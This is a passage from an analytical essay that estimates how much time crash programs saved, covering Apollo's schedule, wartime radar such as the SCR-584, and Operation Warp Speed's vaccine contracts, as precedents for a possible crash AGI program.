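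Engineers had once expected at least ten uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, and Holmes had planned six, but NASA flew two. At its fastest, in 1969, the agency launched a Saturn V about every two months. At that rate, cutting four test flights saved perhaps eight months of launches, and cutting eight saved perhaps 16. Von Braun thought a landing as early as 1969 would have been impossible without all-up testing. Unlike Holmes's proposal, all-up testing also saved money. As with the choice of lunar orbit rendezvous, NASA gained time by leaving work out rather than by paying to do the same work faster.

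### The fire and the lander

On January 27, 1967, less than four weeks before the first crewed Apollo flight was scheduled, a fire broke out in the spacecraft during a launch-pad test and killed Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. In NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* (2002), Day estimates that the fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year.

The fire probably delayed the landing by much less. Before the fire, according to Day, the landing was expected in late 1968. But Logsdon reports that at the end of 1966 Apollo's managers in Washington were saying publicly that a landing attempt would be difficult before the second half of 1969. When von Braun told a magazine that month that 1968 was possible if everything went well, Webb sent him an annoyed memorandum. If the managers were right, the fire delayed the landing little or not at all. Even by Day's date, the delay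 was less than a year, since the crew landed in July 1969.

The explanation is that the lander was already overweight and well behind schedule before the fire. Day notes that no lander that could reach the surface was available until the summer of 1969. One company was still working on the lander while another rebuilt the main spacecraft, so the two delays overlapped.

This also suggests that paying for Holmes's six months would have been a poor use of money. Day thinks more money would not have produced a lander any sooner, because technical problems held up its designers, not a shortage of people. Day is judging with hindsight, and the company had only just won the contract when Kennedy's meeting took place. But NASA's list of uses for the $427 million did not mention the lander, so the money would have sped up rockets and spacecraft that then had to wait for the lander.

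### How much sooner

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1961 | Dryden | 1967 at the earliest |
| April 1961 | Von Braun | 1967 or 1968, with a crash program |
| October 1962 | Webb | Late 1967 |
| September 1963 | Mueller's reviewers | Late 1971 |
| December 1966 | Apollo's managers | Second half of 1969 |

Armstrong and Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969, missing Webb's target by more than a year and a half but meeting Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. NASA had deliberately aimed about two years ahead of the public date, and it used up most of that margin.

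The slower plan scheduled the landing between 1971 and the end of 1974, so Apollo beat that schedule by one and a half to five and a half years. But plans slip, and Apollo itself took about 25 percent longer, counting from Kennedy's speech, than its late 1967 target allowed. If the slower plan had overrun by the same proportion, the landing would have come between 1973 and 1978, and Apollo would have saved four to nine years. An unhurried program might have slipped less, since its schedule had more slack. A fair estimate of the saving is two to nine years, with a midpoint near five, which would mean that Apollo went about 1.6 times as fast as the slower plan would have.

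This assumes that someone would have paid for the slower plan. Eisenhower had refused, and Kennedy had put off the decision until Gagarin flew. A slower program would have needed its largest budgets in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but NASA's budget began to fall after 1965 as the Vietnam War and new social programs took priority. Congress might easily have canceled a landing that was still five years away.

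Even on its fast schedule, Apollo was in some danger. By the autumn of 1963 Kennedy was proposing a joint mission with the Soviet Union, and his budget office was asking in a draft review whether to back away from the goal. After his assassination that November, Logsdon writes, the program became in a sense a memorial to him, and any chance of retreat vanished. The deadline may have mattered most because it meant the expensive years were over before political support ran out.

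### The Soviet program

The United States had no competitor in the first years of the Moon race. In late 1962, Soviet leaders had not committed to a landing, and according to Day they did not believe the Americans were serious. Bell told Kennedy at the time that there was no evidence of a Soviet rocket large enough for the job. The Soviet government did not approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech.

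The Soviet Union then spent less than the United States and divided the work among rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine builder, over which fuel to use, and turned to a bureau with little experience of rocket engines. NASA also had a bitter technical dispute, over lunar orbit rendezvous, but Webb had the authority to end it, and the losing side accepted the decision.

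Mueller's shortcut of flying all stages live from the first launch worked for the Saturn V, whose parts engineers had already tested thoroughly on the ground. NASA had built a large site in Mississippi to fire the stages before flight. Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live from the first launch, but Soviet engineers never tested its complete 30-engine first stage before flight. All four N1 launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972, and the Soviet government gave up the program in the mid-1970s.

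The Soviet Union's failure to land people on the Moon shows that an early lead in rockets was not enough. Its Moon landing program started late, spent less than Apollo and had no single authority over the work, so the failure does not show which of these mattered most. It also cannot be used to measure how much time Apollo saved, because the Soviet program has no completion time to compare with Apollo's.

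## Wartime radar: rapid development through use in the field

Wartime radar included many products, so the time saved has to be measured for one piece of equipment at a time. Britain built its Chain Home warning stations before the war began. A separate effort produced microwave radar, which could fit into a trailer or an aircraft. It started with a British invention in 1940, and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT did much of the work of turning that invention into equipment.

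### What radar does

A radar set sends out a very short burst of radio waves and then listens for an echo. Radio waves cover about 328 yards in a millionth of a second and have to go out and back, so the echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away arrives after about six millionths of a second. To find the direction, the operator sends the pulses in a narrow beam and notes where the antenna is pointing when the echo is strongest. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, the American government's official account of 1945, explains that the sharpness of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna. Roughly,

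beam width (in radians) ≈ wavelength / antenna width

When the war began, engineers could generate strong pulses only at wavelengths of about a meter and a half or longer. Producing a beam three or four degrees wide at a meter and a half takes a dish 90 feet across. At ten centimeters, a six-foot dish gives the same beam and fits on a trailer.

The known generators of much shorter waves supplied at most about a hundredth of the necessary power. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and a hundredth of the power gives about a third of the range. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, working at the University of Birmingham on a problem set by the Admiralty, built a cavity magnetron that produced strong waves with a wavelength of about ten centimeters.

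### Chain Home

In the winter of 1934–35 the British Air Ministry set up a committee on air defense under the scientist Henry Tizard. Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, proposed detecting aircraft by radio echoes, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins did the calculations. In February 1935, near Daventry, Wilkins used makeshift equipment to detect an aircraft up to eight miles away.

The designers had settled the main features of the network by that autumn. Construction of five stations around the Thames estuary began in 1936, and Royal Air Force crews were operating all five by March 1938. When war broke out in September 1939, the chain was working and a second type of station, for detecting low-flying aircraft, had begun operating.

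Going from a field test to a working network took only three years, partly because the designers used wavelengths of roughly five to 15 meters, for which transmitters already existed. But at these wavelengths the beam was about 150 degrees wide, and bearings could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees. This was accurate enough to send fighters to the right area by day, but at night pilots needed radar in their own aircraft. In August 1939 the Air Ministry asked for 30 airborne sets within 30 days, and engineers had installed them all by the end of September. Night fighters did not have a good set in large numbers until early 1941.

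### One radar from prototype to combat

On October 12, 1940, members of the British mission that had brought the magnetron to Washington suggested two microwave radar projects to the Americans, one for night fighters and one for aiming antiaircraft guns. The second became the SCR-584. It swung its beam in a small circle around the line of sight, and motors turned the antenna toward the side with the stronger echo until it pointed straight at the aircraft. An electronic computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories then aimed up to four guns.

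The Radiation Laboratory started work in November 1940, and by December it had a primitive microwave set on a roof at MIT, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A prototype of the gun radar was running by April 1941. To test it, the engineers connected it to a bomber's gun turret, replaced the guns with a camera and had a friend fly a light plane nearby. The photographs from May 31 showed that the turret had followed the plane accurately.

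| Stage | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, up to a prototype that could track an aircraft | October 1940 to May 1941 | 8 months |
| Engineering, up to a demonstration of the complete system | June 1941 to April 1942 | 10 months |
| Production, from the order to the first delivery | April 1942 to May 1943 | 13 months |
| Approval tests, corrections and delivery to the troops | May 1943 to February 1944 | 9 months |

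The Army ordered more than 1,200 sets the day after the demonstration, but the SCR-584 did not enter combat until February 1944, at Anzio in Italy. Research took only a fifth of the project's 40 months. If the laboratory had produced its prototype overnight, the radar would have entered combat eight months earlier, and the project would have been 1.25 times as fast.

Production took longer than anyone at the laboratory had expected. According to Gross and Sampat, its scientists at first thought they could give a manufacturer a rough working model and leave the rest to the factory. But few companies had the equipment or experience, and those that did were busy with other war contracts. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts, and some had to work out new ways to pack and ship them. Eventually, manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device and prepare the drawings,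 and the scientists stayed involved through manufacturing design and production.

InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), a secret Army progress report that the museum has since published, describes work on the radar after the first deliveries. In August 1943 the Army was still running approval tests on the first production models. Scientists from the Radiation Laboratory had visited General Electric's factory and found a vacuum tube producing unwanted oscillations in several sets, which they fixed by adding a small resistor. The Army's engineers recommended testing one new set from each manufacturer every month until November. They were also trying to fit the whole radar onto a lighter trailer, but the components and their housing weighed about 5,900 pounds, considerably more than that trailer could carry.

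The Army had therefore accepted its first sets before it finished testing the production model. This overlap probably saved some months, which was worth a fault that a resistor could fix. But bureaucratic problems delayed deliveries to the front, and crews presumably needed part of the nine months to learn the equipment. A Navy version was operating on two aircraft carriers by October 1943, four months before the Army's original was used in combat.

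### Users and enemies

Thousands of ordinary soldiers and sailors had to use radar, whereas the bomb and Apollo each had to work only a few times, for people trained for that one task. What radar's users learned changed the equipment. In March 1941 the Radiation Laboratory flew its first airborne microwave set, designed to find enemy bombers, and discovered that it was extremely good at finding ships and submarines. By the end of the year a British Liberator bomber carried a prototype to demonstrate to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that patrolled the sea.

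The laboratory posted staff at the front and at military bases, where they worked out tactics, solved installation problems and trained operators. Gross and Sampat explain that this was necessary because military testers without expert help often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial. Soldiers might give up on a set because of one early fault, or rely on it for a job it could not do. Manufacturers often had to make major changes in the middle of a production run in response to experience in battle.

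Results could improve a great deal after a device went into service. In the summer of 1944, the SCR-584 radar helped defend England against German V-1 flying bombs, alongside the Bell computer and a new fuze that exploded a shell near its target. Guns on the coast destroyed 17 percent of the V-1s that entered their zone in the first week and 74 percent in the last week of August. The shells fired per V-1 destroyed fell from 2,500 to 100. More equipment was arriving throughout, so the improvement did not come from practice alone.

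Experience in the field could also mislead planners. Britain's success with radar in the air battles of 1940 led them to think of it as equipment for static defense, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, and even radar's supporters largely overlooked its value for attack. As late as January 1943, American factories had delivered almost no radar meant mainly for offensive use. Users are good at reporting faults in their equipment, but they may not ask for untried uses.

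The enemy also forced changes in radar. A jammer drowns out the echo by transmitting on the radar's own frequency, and it has an advantage because its signal travels only one way. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, American scientists began work on jamming and deceiving enemy radar. That work moved from MIT to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people. From 1943 on, the federal research office committed $26 million to the division responsible for countermeasures and $105 million to the radar division, so about a fifth of the combined money went to defeating radar. A radar that worked well one year could be nearly useless the next, so engineers had to keep improving their designs.

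### Twenty-five years in five

People sometimes say that the war compressed decades of radar development, 25 years in one version, into about five. The claim probably comes from *Five Years at the Radiation Laboratory*, a commemorative volume that MIT published in 1946. If so, it was the laboratory's opinion of its own work, not a measurement. During the war, *Radio Age*, a magazine that the Radio Corporation of America published from 1941, used the same number to make the opposite point. It said that radar was "no overnight development" and that the war effort had drawn on 25 years of peacetime science since 1918. The company sold radio equipment, so it had its own reasons to praise prewar research.

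The history of radar before the war mostly supports the magazine's account. Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that solid objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 a German engineer patented a way for ships to use the waves to detect obstacles. In 1922 two civilian scientists working for the US Navy noticed that a passing steamer disturbed a radio signal. In 1925 two physicists in Washington used short radio pulses to measure the height of a reflecting layer in the upper atmosphere. During the 1930s, researchers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany independently developed this pulse method into radar.

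Four countries developed radar within a few years of each other, so it would probably have been invented anyway. The war cannot have sped up work that was finished before it began, although fear of bombing clearly hurried the British. A fairer test is to compare similar radars built under different degrees of urgency.

| Radar | Work began | First operated or delivered | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
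| Chain Home (Britain) | February 1935 | March 1938 | 3 years 1 month |
| Long-range warning radar (US Army) | Early 1936 | October 1940 | About 4 years 8 months |
| SCR-268 gun and searchlight radar (US Army) | Early 1936 | 1940 | 4 to 5 years |
| SCR-584 gun radar (United States) | October 1940 | May 1943 | 2 years 7 months |

By this measure, Britain was about a year and a half faster than the US Army at building a warning radar. Dating the American work from mid-1937, when the Air Corps formally asked for a long-range set, shrinks the gap to three months. But by then the Army's laboratory had a working short-range radar to build on.

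The two gun radars allow a comparison within one country. The SCR-584 took roughly one and a half to two and a half years less than its peacetime predecessor, so the wartime project was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. The true saving could be smaller, because the later team started with what the Army had learned about pulses and was given the magnetron. It could also be larger, because the SCR-584 was a much more complicated machine. A reasonable range for the time saved on a major microwave radar is one to three years, which is about the same as the estimate for the bomb's crash methods and far less than two decades.

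The figure of 25 years makes more sense as a measure of how much work people did. The Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. At that size, it put in as many hours in one year as a group of 20 would in about 200 years. Its staff worked on more than 100 different radar systems, but the SCR-584 still took over three years to reach the battlefield. The extra people mostly allowed the laboratory to develop more kinds of radar at once, and did much less to speed up any one of them.

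### How the research office worked

The Radiation Laboratory was the largest contractor of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed. Gross and Sampat assembled OSRD's contracts from the National Archives and compared the agency's programs on radar, fission, penicillin and malaria. OSRD had only about 1,500 people at its peak because it paid universities and companies to do the research. It spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. Ten universities received over 60 percent of the money. MIT alone received 23 percent, nearly all of it for radar.

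The agency saved time especially on paperwork. It could review a proposal within a week and send a letter that let work begin weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The Radiation Laboratory opened several months before its contract was final. OSRD's contracts specified a problem and a report date but not a method. They typically ran for about six months, with an understanding that good work would continue. Officials chose researchers for speed and quality and accepted that this would concentrate the money in a few places.

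Radar differed from the bomb program in how it dealt with uncertainty. Gross and Sampat describe the fission work as parallel and the radar work as mostly sequential, with each version improving on the last. They suggest the sequential approach was possible because the underlying science was more advanced, especially once Britain had supplied the magnetron. A quick trial of the current model could therefore show what to fix, and a second team starting from a different principle would have added little.

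OSRD should not be judged by radar alone, because its medical programs had more mixed results. Its malaria researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but troops took atabrine, which had been on the market before the war. The most important new drug, chloroquine, came too late to help in the fighting. OSRD backed both producing penicillin from mold and synthesizing it. Monthly output from mold rose from 118 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion a year later. Synthesis failed, but the chance that it might work reportedly made companies slower to invest in factories for the mold method. Pursuing approaches in parallel can therefore cause delays as well as add expense when a private company has to bet on one of them.

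None of this measures how long the same research would have taken without OSRD, and Gross and Sampat warn that many of the firsthand accounts come from people who had policies to promote. Their statistical evidence concerns the program's later effects. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded and found that its spending helped create technology clusters around the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs until at least the 1970s. The program could have had these effects even if it had not made any weapon available sooner.

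Gross and Sampat think the OSRD model suits a crisis that raises many urgent problems at once. They argue that the American response to Covid-19 focused too narrowly on vaccines and would have benefited from one agency coordinating research on treatments, tests and hospital practice as well. They think the model fits climate change less well because, although that problem also has many users with different needs, private companies have to buy and install the results. They note that the United States had little federal funding for outside research in 1940, whereas today it has thousands of capable companies and nearly 300 active research universities, so a new agency would have a smaller gap to fill.

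A crash AGI program would also take people from other work. Gross and Sampat, comparing wartime and Covid-19 policy, list managing disruption to other research as one of four main trade-offs. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD projects involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists.

### Radar as a model for AI

Of the four programs, radar's development most resembles AI's. One technique had many applications, improved versions followed quickly, and adversaries looked for ways to defeat each one. Radar's developers received a stream of reports from ordinary users, as AI companies do every day, while the bomb and Apollo programs had nothing comparable. Radar also depended on its users' willingness to change how they worked, as AI does in businesses that adopt it.

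Radar is a weaker precedent on the question most important to the case for a crash program, which is how much sooner a state could bring about AGI, because radar had no equivalent threshold. Its history shows that a well-funded effort can produce a great many useful devices in five years, each perhaps one to three years earlier than otherwise. That could reasonably encourage someone who expects AGI to emerge from a long series of gradually better products. But much of the government's contribution was to connect laboratories, factories and users. Those connections hardly existed in 1940, whereas AI companies already have them.

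For anyone who thinks AGI still requires a missing idea, the magnetron is the more relevant precedent. When Bush's organization set up its Microwave Committee in July 1940, the project seemed highly speculative because the Americans had no good source of power at microwave wavelengths. Two months later the British brought them the magnetron, which a small university group had built before the Radiation Laboratory existed. The war had prompted that work too, but the thousands of people and billions of dollars came afterward. Without the magnetron, the Americans would have had to start with the Navy's weaker tubes, and more money might not have produced a replacement any sooner.

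## Operation Warp Speed: what it added to a fast vaccine effort

The United States authorized its first coronavirus vaccine eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and Operation Warp Speed existed for the last seven of those months. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of one of the two winning vaccines four months before the program began. Admirers still often credit the program with the speed of the whole effort. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and his coauthors write that it cut the typical ten-year timeline for a new vaccine to ten months.

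| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese authorities share the genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and NIH settle their vaccine's genetic sequence | 2 |
| March 16 | NIH announces the first injection in a human trial | 65 |
| May 15 | The government announces Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 198 |
| December 11 | Regulators authorize Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
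| December 18 | Regulators authorize Moderna's vaccine | 342 |
| February 27, 2021 | Regulators authorize Janssen's vaccine | 413 |

### Three baselines

Before Covid-19, the shortest time a vaccine had taken to go from laboratory to use was four years, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. The usual example is the mumps vaccine, which Maurice Hilleman developed between 1963 and 1967. The Covid-19 vaccines took three years less.

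This comparison and the one with the ten-year norm both slightly overstate the newer vaccines' speed advantage, because the older figures measure time to a full license rather than to emergency authorization. GAO explains that a license application typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, while the emergency authorizations relied on a median of about two months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not license Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021, 19 months after the virus's genome was published, but people could get the shots from December 2020, the date that matters most for public health.

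A forecast from early 2020 makes a better baseline than either. In February, Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, said a vaccine would be available in 12 to 18 months, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan thought this unlikely, if not impossible. The first vaccine arrived two to eight months earlier than Fauci had forecast. Fauci made his forecast three months before the government announced Warp Speed, but he surely assumed some public support, since his own agency was helping to develop a vaccine.

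### Work done before 2020

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. For a new virus, developers can keep most of the product and change the instructions, which is how Moderna and NIH designed theirs in two days.

Vaccine developers relied on earlier solutions to two problems. Bare mRNA cannot easily get into a cell, so researchers had learned to wrap it in tiny particles of fat. The spike protein also changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and scientists studying earlier coronaviruses had found a way to lock it in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

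Earlier work also shortened testing. All six companies told GAO that they drew on experience with their technology for steps they would normally repeat for each vaccine. One relied on more than ten earlier animal toxicology studies instead of running new ones. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, had already used its technology for an Ebola vaccine.

A commentary in Fortune (2023) concludes that crash programs "can apply new science, but they do not generate it." *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* attributes the vaccines' speed mostly to organization, on the grounds that the main vaccine technologies all existed before 2020. The two views are compatible, since existing technology cannot by itself explain why companies moved so much faster in 2020 than in 2019, but without it the program would first have had to fund years of research.

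### Faster trials

Vaccine trials normally run in three phases, growing from a few dozen volunteers to tens of thousands. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before starting phase 3, a step that might ordinarily take six months. Other companies combined the first two phases, and every company that reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials.

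To save time, one company did not look for the smallest effective dose. It chose a dose likely to work, accepting that it might be higher than necessary. That choice can slow vaccination when doses are scarce. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, point out that halving the active ingredient would double effective capacity if the smaller dose still worked.

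The pandemic itself sped up phase 3. These trials compare how many people fall ill in a vaccinated group and a placebo group, and they need a certain number of cases before the comparison means much. With *N* people in each group, a monthly infection rate *r* among the unvaccinated and a vaccine of efficacy *e*, the time to reach *n* cases is roughly

*t* = *n* / (*N* × *r* × (2 − *e*))

Suppose a trial of a 95 percent effective vaccine has 20,000 people in each group and needs 160 cases. If 0.4 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the cases take 1.9 months to accumulate. At 0.1 percent, they take 7.6 months.

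Some researchers worried in early 2020 that the virus would be under control by the time the trials began, leaving too few cases to test the vaccines. Others proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers so that trials would not have to wait for natural infections. The autumn wave made this unnecessary for the first vaccines. A high infection rate could not shorten the two months of safety monitoring, so the wave mostly prevented further delay after those two months.

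Warp Speed contributed to the trials of the five companies that took its development money. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes a federal trial network that officials conceived in April 2020. The network became part of the program in May and wrote common protocols for the different vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, said in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) that 20 to 40 percent of the trial sites were linked to NIH.

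### Paying before the results

Most of the program's money went into manufacturing. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) divides the work into five steps: finding a vaccine, testing it, making the active substance, putting it into vials and distributing it. Warp Speed paid companies to make the active substance and fill the vials during the trials, without waiting for the phase 3 results.

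Moderna shows how this worked. It was a start-up that had never sold a product and had no commercial factory.

1. In April 2020, before Warp Speed existed, the government committed $430 million to clinical trials and preparations for larger-scale manufacturing, with milestones at which officials could stop.
2. In May it added $53 million to expand manufacturing.
3. In July it added $472 million for the phase 3 trial.
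4. In August it ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with another $3 a dose if regulators authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Moderna could now line up equipment, materials and contractors. Lonza made the active substance in New Hampshire, and Catalent filled the vials in Indiana.
5. On December 11, with the trial results in hand, the government ordered another 100 million doses.

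If the vaccine had failed in November, the government could have lost up to about $2.2 billion on the first four steps, excluding the bonus. The actual loss would have depended on how much work Moderna had finished, since the government paid by milestone and could cancel the rest. GAO found that the other companies' contracts divided the risk differently.

| Company | First production award, for 100 million doses | What the government would have paid for a failed vaccine |
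| --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | Nothing |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | Milestone payments up to cancellation |
| Janssen | $1.0 billion, August 2020 | Full price for finished doses, part of the price for unfinished ones |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | A share based on work completed, plus reasonable costs of stopping |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | A negotiated sum for work done |
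| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | A negotiated sum for work done |

Some of these bets failed. By the end of 2021, the FDA had not authorized the AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi vaccines, whose first production awards totaled $4.6 billion. Janssen's vaccine worked, but a Maryland plant that made it had to close for four months in 2021 because of poor manufacturing practices. The plant, run by Emergent BioSolutions, also made AstraZeneca's vaccine. According to Bown, about 300 million doses of the two vaccines were contaminated or expired and had to be thrown away. The Defense Department had lent quality control staff to the plant, which could not hire enough of its own.

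### Six candidates

Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn planned a portfolio of eight vaccines, two from each of four technologies, according to Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. The program ended up with six: two using mRNA, two using a harmless virus to carry the genetic instructions, and two made from the spike protein itself. Neither the mRNA nor the viral-carrier method had yet produced a vaccine licensed in the United States.

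Athey and colleagues describe a model of how likely such a portfolio was to work. In the model, a candidate fails if there is a problem with Covid-19 vaccines in general (a 10 percent chance), its technology (20 percent for most technologies, 40 percent for mRNA), its subtype (20 percent) or the individual product (50 percent for one already in phase 3). An mRNA vaccine in phase 3 therefore had about a 22 percent chance of success (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

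These figures give about a three in four chance that at least one of Warp Speed's six candidates would succeed, on the generous assumption that all six reached phase 3. So the program could easily have failed. Athey and colleagues report that the best portfolio would have had 27 candidates and cost more than three times the $18 billion they say the government spent. But the gains from adding candidates shrink quickly. In their ranking, the sixth candidate adds 3.7 percentage points to the chance of success and the twentieth adds 0.2. Such small gains can justify building a factory only because a pandemic costs so much.

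The model leaves out the risk that several vaccine candidates fail together because they share a factory. Warp Speed chose candidates that used different technologies but had several of them share factories. Janssen and AstraZeneca both relied on Emergent, Moderna and Janssen both used Catalent to fill vials, and Novavax and Sanofi both used Fujifilm. When Emergent's plant closed, two of the six candidates lost their American source of active substance at once.

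### Priority orders

The government gave the vaccine contracts a DO rating, the lower of the two ratings under the Defense Production Act. Apollo had the higher rating, DX. A company with a rated contract passes the rating on to its suppliers. By December 2020 officials had also rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

At one factory, items that used to ship within a week took four to 12 weeks during the pandemic. A priority rating could therefore save at most three to 11 weeks on each item. Most companies told GAO that the ratings had helped them keep getting materials.

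The priority ratings hurt suppliers' other customers. Catalent had to break a contract to fill vials of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Officials reported that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, although the health department blamed the shortages mainly on worldwide demand. Bown adds that suppliers could not charge more for rated orders, which may have worsened shortages by giving suppliers less reason to expand.

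Pfizer refused a priority rating in July and then ran short of supplies, perhaps because its rivals had priority. It asked for help and received a rating on December 22. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, later suggested that the program had put obstacles in Pfizer's way, or been slow to remove them, because the company had declined federal money, according to Citeline's *Pfizer’s Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed*. Bourla was promoting a book about Pfizer's vaccine when he said this, so his account is hardly neutral. But if he was even partly right, giving Moderna and Janssen priority saved them time in part by delaying Pfizer.

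### Advance purchase as a tool

A government can pay a company's costs whether or not the product works (push funding), or promise to buy the product if it works (pull funding). Pfizer's contract used only pull funding, while Moderna's combined the two. Pull funding costs the buyer nothing if the product fails, but it has to be large enough to compensate the company for the risk of failure.

Athey and colleagues work through an example in which a company builds enough capacity to vaccinate 250 million people in three months. That takes capacity for a billion courses a year, which costs $10 billion at $10 per course of annual capacity. If the government covers 85 percent, the company risks $1.5 billion, or $6 for each of the 250 million courses. With an 18.4 percent chance of success, it must earn $6 / 0.184, or about $33, per course above its production costs to break even. Without this push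 funding, it would need about $217.

Pfizer accepted $39 for a two-dose course. It already had factories, could sell to other governments and may well have rated its chances much higher. Few small companies could have taken the same deal. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a buyer in a hurry fund factories directly and bear most of the risk, while leaving the company some direct incentive to succeed.

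An ordinary purchase price gives a company little reason to hurry. A company that sells a billion vaccine courses at $40 each earns $40 billion whether delivery takes a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes 12 times as much capacity. Penalties for late delivery may not solve this. The European Union sued AstraZeneca for delivering only a third of 300 million doses on time, and asked for 10 euros per dose for each day of delay. The judge extended the deadlines and limited the penalty to 10 euros per dose in total. Athey and colleagues therefore prefer contracts for factory capacity to contracts for doses, since a buyer who orders doses may join a long queue.

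### What earlier capacity was worth

In the same economists' simplest calculation, the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month, so building vaccine factories during the trials saves $3 trillion by finishing vaccination three months sooner. A more detailed model in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) also gives $3.0 trillion. Doubling that capacity from three billion to six billion courses a year would have been worth another $2.6 trillion.

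These figures estimate the value of three months, but the three months are an assumption. They also cover factories worldwide, many of which other governments or the companies themselves funded. Several of the economists had lobbied for this kind of spending. One of them wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from two billion to three billion courses, and that he felt pretty good about the group's work to encourage Warp Speed.

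Their case for spending is still very strong. Even if they overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, the true benefit would be $30 billion, more than the $18 billion they say the program spent on its six candidates.

### Doses against targets

Most people still could not get a vaccine when the first ones were authorized. At the launch in May 2020, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, about ten times the actual number. In August, he and Hepburn wrote of delivering 300 million doses, the official goal, in the first half of 2021.

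By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to deliver by the end of March. Weekly releases averaged 8 million doses until mid-February and 24 million from late February through March. According to GAO, the companies had released 226 million doses by March 29, including Janssen's. By the end of June, Pfizer and Moderna alone had supplied more than 360 million. The program therefore missed Slaoui's first forecast badly but met the one he gave in August.

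Giving the shots was a separate bottleneck. As of March 27, the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million. The gap had been more serious in January, when Slaoui acknowledged that vaccinations were running at a third to a half of the planned rate. The federal government had offered states and localities about $340 million to prepare, less than 3 percent of the $13 billion it had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. Local officials complained that they did not know how many doses would arrive or when.

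Outside China, the United States was the first to make 100 million doses available, in February 2021, but the European Union passed its total production in May and India did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. Bown argues that the US government might have used new contracts in early 2021 to expand capacity for the rest of the world, but did not.

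### Pfizer and the foreign vaccines as controls

Pfizer's effort is the best available evidence of what would have happened without Warp Speed. The company took no federal money for development or production, and its vaccine was the first that American regulators authorized. The Cato Institute, which is skeptical of industrial policy, reports that Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech feared that public funding would politicize or delay their work. In May 2020 Pfizer announced that it would spend $150 million to make room in its own plants, partly by moving production of other medicines to contractors. It had begun trials in Germany and the United States before it signed its American contract in July.

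Pfizer is only a partial control, however. Slaoui said that 90 percent of the program's contribution to Pfizer's effort was a financial incentive to take the risk. A guaranteed sale of $1.95 billion surely made it easier for Pfizer to spend freely on a large trial and factories. BioNTech also received 475 million euros from the German government and the European Union. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of federal development money than about the effect of public money in general.

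Moderna received about $955 million from the American government for development, trials and early manufacturing, and finished a week after Pfizer. The money let a start-up with no products keep pace with one of the world's largest drug companies, and if Pfizer's vaccine had failed, Moderna's would have been the first.

Other countries authorized vaccines at about the same time as the United States. Britain authorized Pfizer's on December 2, 2020 and Oxford-AstraZeneca's on December 30, and China approved one from the state-owned company Sinopharm a day later. None of these is a clean control either, since AstraZeneca had American money from May and China ran its own state program. But they make it hard to believe the world would have waited years for a vaccine without Warp Speed.

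### How much time the program saved

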